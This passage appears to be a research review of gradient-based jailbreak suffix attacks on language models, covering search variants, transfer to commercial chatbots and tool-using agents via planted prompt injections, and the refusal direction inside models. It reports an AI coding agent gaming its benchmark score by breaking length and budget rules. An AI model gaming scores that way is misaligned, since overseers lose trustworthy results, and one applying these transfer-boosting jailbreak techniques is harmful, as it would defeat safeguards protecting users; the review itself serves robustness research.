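
Over 1,000 GCG steps, Li and colleagues found that the swaps GCG selected usually replaced tokens with positive gradients. MAGIC therefore changes tokens only at those positions, several per candidate (three if nine positions qualify, for example). This adds no measurable time per step, so cutting the steps from 510 to 334 makes the search about 1.5 times faster.

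Changing several tokens at once is risky because each gradient describes the effect of one swap while the rest of the string stays fixed. Two swaps that help separately may cancel each other. I-GCG therefore tests single swaps first, then combinations of the best ones. The extra tests raised its time per step to 9.3 seconds in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

### Many short searches

BOSS, the method from *Breadth Beats Depth*, replaces one long search with many short ones. It uses a scoring rule both to decide which strings to continue and to choose the final string. On Llama 2, the full method had a success rate of 78.7%, compared with 65.2% when the rule was used only for the final choice, so using it to decide which strings to continue also helps.

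With the total fixed at 500 updates, several starts gave better results than one, and results often peaked at around ten starts. With more starts than that, each search gets fewer steps, and weak strings take up more of the budget.

The gain also varied between base methods. On Llama 2, BOSS raised the success rate of I-GCG from 29.8% to 66.8% and that of GJO, a variant with a looser target, from 64.3% to 82.7%. On another source model, Yi-1.5-9B, I-GCG gained 55 percentage points and GJO gained one. The caption to the Yi results says the standard deviations are placeholders, so they can't be used to judge whether GJO's gain is more than chance.

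BOSS cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195. The paper credits the staged search, but 500 updates with 128 candidates each should take the same number of passes however they are divided, as long as every update covers the same requests. GCG normally adds requests one at a time, so BOSS's frequent restarts may have kept it working on fewer requests for much of the run. The higher success rate is therefore easier to interpret than the shorter time.

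### Cheaper gradients

Ciosek and colleagues predict gradients instead of computing them with a backward pass. With this change, GCG handled 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. The paper's headline 532% increase comes from attacks on embeddings and doesn't apply to GCG.

Even the smaller gain may not carry over to standard settings. In a step with 512 candidates, the gradient accounts for only three of the 515 passes, so eliminating it would save less than 1% of the operations. By the same count, a 1.5-fold gain would require a step with no more than about six candidates. The runs by Ciosek and colleagues were fast, with 25 true-gradient steps on Qwen2.5-3B taking about five seconds. Li and colleagues needed 8.9 seconds for one step, though on a larger model. Running time can also include delays that the operation count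 leaves out.

The predictor must be trained separately for each model, objective and kind of request. For one of the embedding attacks, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after at least 1,280 attacks.

Continuous searches can save much more computation because they don't test hundreds of candidates. Cakar and colleagues report that theirs ran about 33 times as fast as GCG and performed at least as well. The speedup is plausible because their GCG runs tested 128 candidates per step, which took 131 passes, while a continuous step takes three or four. The evidence on performance is weaker because they generated only one string for each configuration in their longest runs.

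### Thirty-three methods on one budget

Most of these papers compare a new method with a few older ones, often at the older methods' default settings. Panfilov and colleagues instead ran 33 methods, published between 2019 and 2026, with the same budget of $10^{17}$ operations. Each method had to find a 15-token string that made a model produce ten random tokens. The prompt contained no request, so there was no refusal to override.

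Random targets test the search itself, because a method can't exploit their meaning. The task is possible in principle, since a short instruction to repeat the ten tokens would fit in the string, but none of the searches found one.

To make the comparison fair, Panfilov and colleagues removed features designed for jailbreaking, such as judges and extra weight on the first target token. They removed TAO-Attack's penalties and kept only its ranking. A poor result therefore doesn't mean the full method is poor at overriding refusals.

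They also used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, on 25 of the methods. Each method had 100 trials on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows average losses on new random targets, including results for two search algorithms written by an AI agent:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
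| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Hu and colleagues' search | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Best tuned older method | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

These losses are per target token, so a loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each token, 2.51 to about 8% and 1.85 to about 16%.

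The best of the tuned older methods is I-GCG, which changes how the gradient passes back through the model's layers. It is unrelated to the I-GCG in the earlier comparisons, which Panfilov and colleagues list as MC-GCG and which averaged 3.88 without tuning.

At default settings, only seven entries beat plain GCG. One was MAC, at 3.85, so momentum helped more here than in the jailbreaking runs. MAGIC averaged 5.18, worse than GCG, and T-GCG, the randomised variant by Tan and colleagues, averaged 9.95. GBDA and PEZ still did poorly with an equal computing budget, averaging about 11, but the newer continuous searches by Hu and colleagues and by Geisler and colleagues came within 0.04 of GCG.

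Tuning reduced GCG's average from 4.43 to 3.26, which equals the result for TAO-Attack's ranking at its default settings. Only one untuned entry did slightly better, at 3.23. On this task, tuning the 2023 algorithm helped about as much as the best of the later ideas. When a paper compares its new method with GCG at default settings, the difference may come from better settings.

Tuning a search method on one model can also make it worse on another. Tuning lowered the loss of Hu and colleagues' search from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5 but raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2.

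### Search algorithms written by AI agents

Panfilov and colleagues published the first version of their study in March 2026 and later revised it. In the main experiment, they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, to improve the search. The agent wrote programs that search for attack strings rather than writing the strings itself.

The agent started with the code and scores of the older methods. In each round it proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it on a GPU and used the result to plan the next attempt. The March version describes 100 such experiments on random targets, in which the agent moved from Qwen2.5 to Llama 2 and then to Gemma when progress stalled. The agent's sixth experiment reached a lower loss than the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials.

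Some of that progress was specific to the targets used in development. The best Optuna trial had a loss of 1.41 on those targets, but 2.24 on new ones. The loss for the agent's version 82 rose from 0.12 to 0.27, but the agent kept a large lead on Qwen2.5.

The agent's algorithms were the best on average, but results on the other models were mixed. On Llama 3 8B, which was not used in development, the agent's version 53 had a loss of 0.40, compared with 2.01 for the best tuned older method. On Gemma 2 2B, also held out, Hu and colleagues' search did better than either version at its default settings. Tuned GCG also remained ahead on Llama 2, even though the agent had used that model in development.

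A harder test used Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attacker planted a 20-token string in such text and tried to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of answering the user. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the agent's version 63 succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, and the best older method succeeded on 82%. In the March paper, the best older method reached 56%, so the agent's lead is smaller than first reported.

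This test is stronger evidence than the test on random targets, because the agent had never worked on the model or the task. The same algorithm reached 86% on the 8-billion-parameter version with a tenth of the computing budget, which allows nearly as many passes on the smaller model. The larger model was therefore no harder to attack. But the experiment fed token IDs directly to the model without checking that the corresponding text would convert back to the same tokens, so some of these strings might fail if someone typed them in.

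In a separate run against an open-weight safety classifier, the agent's algorithms also succeeded far more often than the older methods.

#### Where the ideas came from

The agent relied heavily on its library of earlier methods. Version 63 combines Hu and colleagues' continuous search with the gradient change from I-GCG and adjusts a few settings. A second agent, which used the model Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination with different settings. Most versions only changed the settings of an existing design. The newer ideas were mainly ways to make progress again when the loss stopped falling, such as replacing a few tokens at random.

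Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm. They think their set-up may be partly responsible, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would also examine what goes wrong along the way. They therefore regard the results as a lower limit on what agents can do. Each run used five A100 GPUs, and the Claude Code subscription cost $200, so other research groups could afford to repeat the experiment.

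#### Gaming the score

When the agent in one run stopped finding real improvements, it began to exploit the scoring rules. It tried many random starting points and kept those that happened to score well, made the string longer than the rules allowed, and started each search from the best string of the previous one. Chaining searches this way eventually reduced the loss from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the gains did not carry over to new requests.

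Chaining searches broke the fixed budget because the final search benefited from computation in earlier searches that its count left out. Published step counts have the same flaw when they leave out the computation used to find a starting string.

### What stronger searches mean for claims of resistance

When a search fails, a working string might still exist that another method or a larger computing budget would find. For example, Tan and colleagues reported a low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, but they ran GCG with fewer steps and candidates than the original GCG experiments used.

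Running the same search for longer isn't enough to test a defence either. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence, TrapSuffix, that aims to lead searches towards useless strings. GCG attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 0.0% of the time, whether they ran for 1,000 steps or 4,000. This is good evidence that more steps alone won't break it. But BOSS improved on GCG by making the searches shorter, and the agent's best algorithms on random targets used continuous search. A test that varies only the number of steps therefore leaves out the changes that have helped most.

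Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least withstand search algorithms that an agent has developed against it. This is a reasonable standard for a strong claim of robustness, but their results don't overturn every older claim. The random targets involved no refusals, and the agent did not improve on tuned GCG for Llama 2, the model used in many of the older results.

Even claims that one model resists better than another can depend on the search method. Qwen2.5 looked the hardest of the five models to control under GCG's default settings, where it had the highest loss, but it had the lowest loss under the agent's version 82. The agent had practised on Qwen2.5, which probably exaggerates the reversal, but a real attacker can also practise on the target model.

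## Whether strings carry over to other model families and sizes

Adversarial strings mainly threaten systems that someone else runs, because anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away. The attacker searches for a string on an open model (the source model) and then tries it on the other system (the receiving model). A string transfers if it also works on the receiving model.

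Adversarial strings had transferred between language models before GCG, though not against refusals. Zou and colleagues note that strings found on a small version of GPT-2 had worked on a larger one. About half of a set of three-token prompts found on GPT-2 had also made davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, produce toxic text.

### The 2023 tests on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues made three strings, each from a 500-step search over 25 requests. Two came from searches on Vicuna 7B and 13B with different random starts. For the third, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model based on LLaMA. They then tried the strings on 388 new requests to five commercial models:

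| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
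| Any of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of the four strings worked. An attacker with one attempt per request would have succeeded much less often. On GPT-4, the best single string worked 34.5% of the time, and even that is slightly too high because Zou and colleagues picked the better of two strings after seeing the results. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any string, so one string added about 27 percentage points and all four added about 39.

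The paper's text and tables report different success rates. The table gives 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, while the summary of results gives 87.9% and 53.6%. The introduction gives a rate of up to 84% for the two models together. The difference matters most for GPT-4, whose success rate is above half in the text but below half in the table.

Joining the strings helped greatly on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, whose responses were more often requests to clarify the input. PaLM-2's answers to the same prompt varied, so Zou and colleagues collected eight per prompt and counted a success if any complied, which makes its figures hard to compare with the rest. With four strings, each request had 32 chances to succeed. If these chances were equal and independent, a success rate of 3.3% per answer would be enough to reach 66%. PaLM-2 never complied without a string, though, so the strings clearly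 had some effect.

The strings almost never worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that a content filter in the chat interface was partly responsible, because it sometimes blocked a request before the model could answer. They got one harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms in the request. On GPT-3.5, one team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request by hand, and nearly all of them then worked with the string.

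The strings also worked on open models not used in the search, with success rates close to 100% on several. One of these was Pythia, which has no refusal training and complied just as often when asked to start its answer with "Sure, here's". Strings optimised on Vicuna 7B alone nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models.

### When a longer search transfers less

During the search on all four source models, Zou and colleagues tracked how well the current string worked on commercial models. Transfer improved over the first half of the run and got worse over the second. They interpreted the decline as overfitting to features of the source models that other models don't share.

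A string might have a loss of 0.8 after 250 steps and work on 40 of 100 requests to the receiving model, then reach a loss of 0.6 after 500 steps but work on only 30. An attacker who sees only the loss would keep the later string, even though it works on fewer requests. Finding the best stopping point requires testing strings on the receiving model, which takes extra queries and may alert its owner. The main tests used the strings with the lowest loss, so stopping earlier might have given higher success rates.

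### A test on thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how reliably strings transfer, using 13 open models from the Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala, MPT, OpenChat, Starling, Llama 2 and Gemma families. They used GCG to produce three strings from each source model or group of models, searching for up to 24 hours per string. They then measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard, and counted any decrease as zero.

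The strings were tested on other models with the same 25 requests that the search had used, so unfamiliar requests couldn't explain a failure.

The searches were first repeated on Vicuna and Guanaco. Some strings worked on MPT, and strings from searches on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco 7B. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. Because negative changes counted as zero, none of the three strings from any source group helped on those models. All three models had preference training, either RLHF or a related method that trains on the preferences directly. OpenChat also resisted the strings, although it had no such training.

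Strings found on preference-trained models also failed to transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, in either direction. The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence about transfer, because the strings barely worked on the 13B model itself. Their average gain there was 4 percentage points, and two of the three produced no harmful answers. The failure from 7B to 13B is stronger evidence, because searches on the 7B model succeeded at least some of the time.

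These results don't directly contradict the earlier experiments. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little on GPT-4. They also got results similar to those of Zou and colleagues on several open models when they used the original requests and judged responses with a phrase list. They dispute the claim that GCG reliably finds strings that work across models. The 2023 tests covered few open models with strong refusal training, which made transfer look more reliable than it is.

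#### Refusals learned from examples alone

Meade and colleagues also compared preference-trained models with models trained to refuse using only example answers. They made several of these second models by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B. They trained one on answers written by Llama 2's chat model and another, Saferpaca, on a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples added.

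Without an adversarial string, the model trained on Llama 2's answers gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling model. But training on those answers did not give it Llama 2's resistance to the search. GCG overrode its refusals within the first few steps, while searches on Starling and the original Llama 2 chat model were slower and less successful.

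Models trained on examples were also easier to attack with strings found on other models. For each receiving model, Meade and colleagues took the best result from 21 sources. Strings transferred well to Koala and Saferpaca but hardly at all to Llama 2 7B or Starling. Taking the best of 21 results favours the attack, so the failures on Llama 2 7B and Starling are more convincing.

### How much depends on the receiving model

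In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on 20 source models and collected 100 strings from each, one per request. They sent all the strings to several other models. Without added defences, Mistral 7B complied 36.6% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 2.5%.

The choice of source model made much less difference than the choice of target. On Mistral, strings from the other models succeeded between 23% and 47% of the time. On Llama 3, strings from every source, including Llama 3 itself, succeeded at most 5% of the time. Low transfer to Llama 3 therefore mostly reflects how hard that model is to attack with this method.

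The exact rates are uncertain. Only 5% of the strings found on Vicuna made Vicuna comply, while a separate set of GCG runs in the same paper must have succeeded at least 32% of the time, because a defence cut their success rate by 32 percentage points. The high rate on Mistral may also include requests that it would have answered with no string, or with any gibberish added. On Mistral, strings found for one request worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, almost regardless of how low their loss was. Wertheizer and colleagues infer from this that the strings share a common effect, but the same result would occur if Mistral's refusals were so fragile that a random string could override many of them.

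Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found a similar pattern with a different method of counting. They used GCG to make 50 strings on each of five models, one for each of 50 requests. They then tried every string on every request and looked for the one that worked most often. In each cell of this table, the first number is the success rate when each request has its own string, and the second is the rate for the best single string:

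| Source model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 34% / 88% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 34% | 16% / 56% | 42% / 80% |
| Llama 3 | 0% / 0% | 2% / 18% | 8% / 26% | 12% / 84% | 44% / 94% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 0% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 22% / 82% | 26% / 94% | 92% / 100% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 2% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 78% / 80% | 20% / 92% | 54% / 92% |
| Vicuna | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 18% / 42% | 50% / 82% | 54% / 80% |

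The best string from another model reached at most 4% on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3. On the other three models, it always reached at least 26%. No strings transferred between the two Llama models in either direction, even though they belong to the same family. Strings from Mistral 0.1 worked far better on Vicuna than on Mistral 0.1 itself, so a receiving model can be easier to attack than the source.

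The table also shows that a string made for one request often works on many others. Success usually rose when the attacker reused the best string instead of making a new one for each request. Huang and colleagues give three reasons: results vary a lot between runs, some requests produce better strings than others, and the usual loss poorly predicts whether a string will work on the request it was optimized for. They confirmed the first two by running GCG ten times from different random starts.

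The second number in each cell applies to a stronger attacker than the first, because finding the best string takes 2,500 queries to the receiving model (all 50 strings with all 50 requests). Some of the improvement is also luck, since the same requests are used to choose the string and to score it.

Even a small change to a model can stop strings from transferring. *Snare* tested strings on base models and on versions with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that modify a model's behaviour. Strings from either version hardly ever worked on the other. But the adapters contained the TrapSuffix defence, so ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

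### Agents that read planted text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) covers newer models and uses the strings for prompt injection against AI agents that can use tools, for example to send messages or move money. The experiments therefore measure how often an agent obeys an instruction that a stranger has planted, which may have little to do with its refusal training.

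The paper used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In each area, it paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker tasks, for 80 pairs in total. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, such as deleting a certain file. This avoided the need for a judge to interpret the agent's words, a major source of error in other studies.

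GCG optimised 15 tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it, over 800 steps. The target was a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the instruction, because targeting the exact tool command worked less well. The paper compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs no access to weights. In TAP, a language model writes the planted text and revises the most promising versions based on how the agent reacts. GPT-5 wrote the attacks in the main experiments.

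On Qwen3-4B, the success rates were:

| Method | One text per task pair | One text for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |

TAP was also faster. A search for one task pair took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG, and a search for a universal text took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9. GPT-5 often wrote the text as an urgent order from an administrator, and this approach worked whether the agent was booking a flight or managing a bank account. GCG's universal strings lost more of their effect on tasks unlike those used in the search.

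To test whether the gradient helped, a further experiment ran GCG with random replacement tokens instead of those suggested by the gradient, and kept everything else the same. In the two areas tested, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%. GCG's success in this setting seems to come from testing many candidates and keeping the best. The experiment used only one small model with long inputs, so the gradient may still help in attacks on refusals.

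To measure transfer, the paper took 20 task pairs and kept only GCG runs that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. It then tried those strings on seven other models:

| Receiving model | String for one task pair | Universal string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
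| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Model size had little effect on transfer within the Qwen family. Strings for single tasks worked about as often on the 235-billion-parameter model as on the 32-billion-parameter one, although the larger model was nearly 60 times the size of the source model. Universal strings worked about three-quarters as often on Qwen3-32B as on the source model, while strings for single tasks worked 40% as often. Searching over many tasks may filter out some features that work only on the source model.

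Some of this success probably came from the planted instruction rather than the string. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in Slack tasks and 20% in banking tasks, but almost never in the other two areas. The larger Qwen models may also follow the instruction without the string.

Transfer nearly disappeared outside the family. GPT-5 also resisted TAP, but less completely. When run directly against GPT-5, TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time with a universal text, and at least one of four attempts worked on 30% of task pairs. The agent was therefore vulnerable to planted instructions, but GCG strings from a small open model were a poor way to exploit it. The paper also cites a large public contest in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model all failed on closed models.

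All these strings came from a single 4-billion-parameter model. Searching on several model families at once might improve transfer, as it did for Claude 1 in 2023. The newest closed models tested date from 2025, so the strings' near-total failure on them may not hold for models released in late 2026.

### Methods meant to raise transfer

The usual target may limit transfer. GCG pushes a model towards one fixed opening, but models differ in how they would naturally begin a compliant answer. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) found that a source model's own answers had losses between 0.04 and 0.24, while the loss on GCG's target stayed well above that range even after the string had overridden the refusal. The search was still optimizing for words the model wouldn't normally choose, which may be useless on another model.

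The paper's alternative, also called GJO in the comparison with BOSS, lets the target follow the model's natural wording. It also relaxes the demands on the target's last tokens, because models have strong and differing formatting preferences, such as how to lay out a numbered list.

Another approach is to make the search reduce refusals directly. *Don’t Say No* (2025) adds a penalty for refusals to the loss and reports strong transfer to black-box models. Huang and colleagues work on the model's internal activations instead. They use the refusal direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Their loss has two parts:

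$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid x) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r \cdot h)^2$$

The first part makes the target $y$ more likely after the input $x$, as in GCG. The second part uses the activations $h$ at the last input token in every layer. The dot product with $\hat r$, the refusal direction, measures how far each activation points towards refusing. Squaring it removes any benefit from pushing the activations far in the opposite direction. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts.

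The search target is the answer the source model writes when its refusals are disabled by editing its activations, rather than a stock phrase. This addresses the same problem as *Guiding not Forcing*, because the search aims for words the model would actually use.

Adding both changes to GCG raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 58%. Strings for single requests then succeeded 82% to 90% of the time on Vicuna and two Mistral models, compared with 8% to 44% for ordinary GCG. On Llama 2, transfer rose only from 0% to 8%.

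Huang and colleagues also tested their best strings from Llama 3 on OpenAI's models, with 50 new requests:

| Search method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with refusal suppression | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with refusal suppression | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The paper's headline rates come from the last row. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from a jailbreak written by a person and makes many small changes to it. It succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4o without refusal suppression, so much of the 76% comes from the human-written text. The second row is a fairer measure of fully automatic, gradient-based search, and it is still a large improvement on plain GCG, which succeeded on one of 50 requests (2%) on GPT-4o.

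The AutoDAN version also worked on reasoning models, with success rates of 54% on o1-mini, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. Plain GCG strings never worked on o3-mini, even with 50 attempts per request. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't protect a model against transferred attacks, though the successful text resembled a human jailbreak more than GCG's gibberish.

Changing the tokens' positions may not reduce transfer. Jeong and colleagues optimised universal strings on Vicuna 7B and spread the tokens through the request. They report that these strings did at least as well as ordinary GCG strings on the 388 requests from the 2023 tests.

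### Why the results disagree

Zou and colleagues suspected that their strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers transfer more easily when one model was trained on the other's outputs. They suggested testing this by training similar models on answers from Claude and GPT-4. In one of their plots, strings from LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better than strings from other sources. But the plot averages over several target models, so it's unclear whether the strings worked better on Claude itself.

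The results from Huang and colleagues count against this explanation. The best GCG string from Vicuna worked on 54% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for the best strings from Llama 2 and Llama 3 and 92% for the best from Mistral 0.1. GPT-3.5 seems to have been vulnerable to strings from almost any model. But OpenAI may have trained later versions of GPT-3.5 specifically to resist strings from Vicuna, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

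Tokeniser differences explain even less. The strings transferred to GPT-3.5 although its tokeniser splits text differently from Vicuna's. In tests by Meade and colleagues, strings from Vicuna failed on Llama 2's chat models, which share Vicuna's tokeniser and base models. A shared tokeniser may still help slightly, because the target model then receives the tokens that the search chose.

The method of counting has a much larger effect on the reported success rate. Huang and colleagues made 2,500 attempts on o1-mini with 50 strings from the AutoDAN version of their attack, and 538 (22%) succeeded. The best single string worked on 54% of requests, and for 88% of requests at least one string worked. A paper could report any of these percentages. Extra attempts don't always help. With 50 plain GCG strings per request, success was 70% on GPT-3.5 but still 2% on GPT-4o.

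The choice of judge changes the rates by less than this. When Huang and colleagues scored the same GPT-4o answers with two judges, Llama Guard 2 classified 44% as harmful and the HarmBench classifier 56%. The agent experiments measured success without a judge, and there was still almost no transfer to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

System prompts may explain some of the failures on open models. Meade and colleagues gave Llama 2, OpenChat and Starling a system prompt that told them to avoid harmful content. Huang and colleagues found that removing such a prompt could raise AutoDAN's success rate from 0% to 32%. Gemma had no system prompt and still resisted, so system prompts can't be the whole explanation. Filters also complicate tests on closed systems. A filter blocked 1,023 of the 2,500 attempts on o1-mini, and the model itself refused another 939.

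The receiving model's safety training fits more of the results than any of these. It would explain why Llama 2 and Llama 3 resist strings from every family, and why copies trained on example answers don't. Internal similarity between models predicts transfer less consistently. Wertheizer and colleagues found that greater similarity went with more transfer within families but slightly less between them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) look for better predictors inside the models.

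## What the strings do inside the model

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, and each of its layers adds its output to those numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the activation at the last token of the chat template, so researchers studying how a string overrides a refusal usually start there.

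### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{h}(x)$$

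Here $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation that request $x$ produces at one layer and one template token. They calculated a candidate for every layer and template token after the request, then kept the one that controlled refusals best on other requests while changing little else.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (4, 0), or $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (1, 0)$ when scaled to a length of one. To remove the direction from an activation, subtract the part that lies along it:

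$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

A harmful request at (4, 1) would move to (0, 1). Adding the full direction to a harmless request at (1, 2) would move it to (5, 2), the harmful average.

Arditi and colleagues tried both changes on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed at every layer and token, they produced harmful answers. With the direction added at one layer, they refused harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. These experiments changed the activations but not the request, so they show that the direction affects refusal and doesn't just accompany it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same two checks on directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama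 3.1 8B.

A single direction doesn't account for every refusal, though. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default one. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt must therefore affect the answer partly through something other than this direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests, including dangerous ones, incomplete ones and ones that need abilities the model lacks. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction almost ended refusals on safety grounds but left refusal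 rates of roughly 30% to 50% in several of the other groups.

What the direction represents is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues later found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. A model can therefore stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful. *Minionese* also describes a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can control refusal.

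### What one string did in one model

Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial string that worked on Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the string, and with random tokens of the same length. The random tokens left the activation at the last token closely aligned with the refusal direction. The adversarial string reduced the alignment to about the level seen with harmless requests.

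To find out how, they picked the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction. A head is a unit of attention with its own weights for how much information to take from each earlier token. The eight heads normally took most of their information from the request. With the string present, they took it from the string instead and added much less to the refusal direction.

An analysis of one string in one model suggests that the string diverts the parts of the model that would otherwise detect harmful content. A single case can't show whether other strings work the same way, or why some work on many requests and others on few.

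### Three measures of a string's effect

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, has enough strings to address the second question. The team ran GCG on Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, they repeated the search 100 times with different random seeds, which gave 10,000 strings per model. They then tried the strings on the other requests. Llama 3 70B judged the answers, and a human checker agreed with 98.65% of 2,000 sampled verdicts.

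Write $\mathbf{h}_0$ for the activation that a request produces alone and $\mathbf{h}_s$ for the activation with string $s$ added. The study uses three measures:

- **Refusal connectivity**, $\mathbf{h}_0 \cdot \mathbf{r}$, is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push**, $\mathbf{h}_0 \cdot \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{h}_s \cdot \mathbf{r}$, is how far the string moves the activation away from refusal.
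- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of whatever movement remains after removing the part along the refusal direction. It measures how far the string moves the activation sideways.

If the refusal direction is again (1, 0) and a string moves a request from (4, 1) to (1, 5), the refusal connectivity is 4, the push is 4 − 1 = 3 and the sideways shift is 5 − 1 = 4. Another string that moved the same request to (3, 1) would have a push of 1 and no sideways shift.

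### Which measures predict success

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a string would work on a request it was not made for, with 990,000 pairs of strings and requests per model. They allowed for the fact that some requests are easier than others and some strings stronger. The table shows the results with all three measures in the regression together:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
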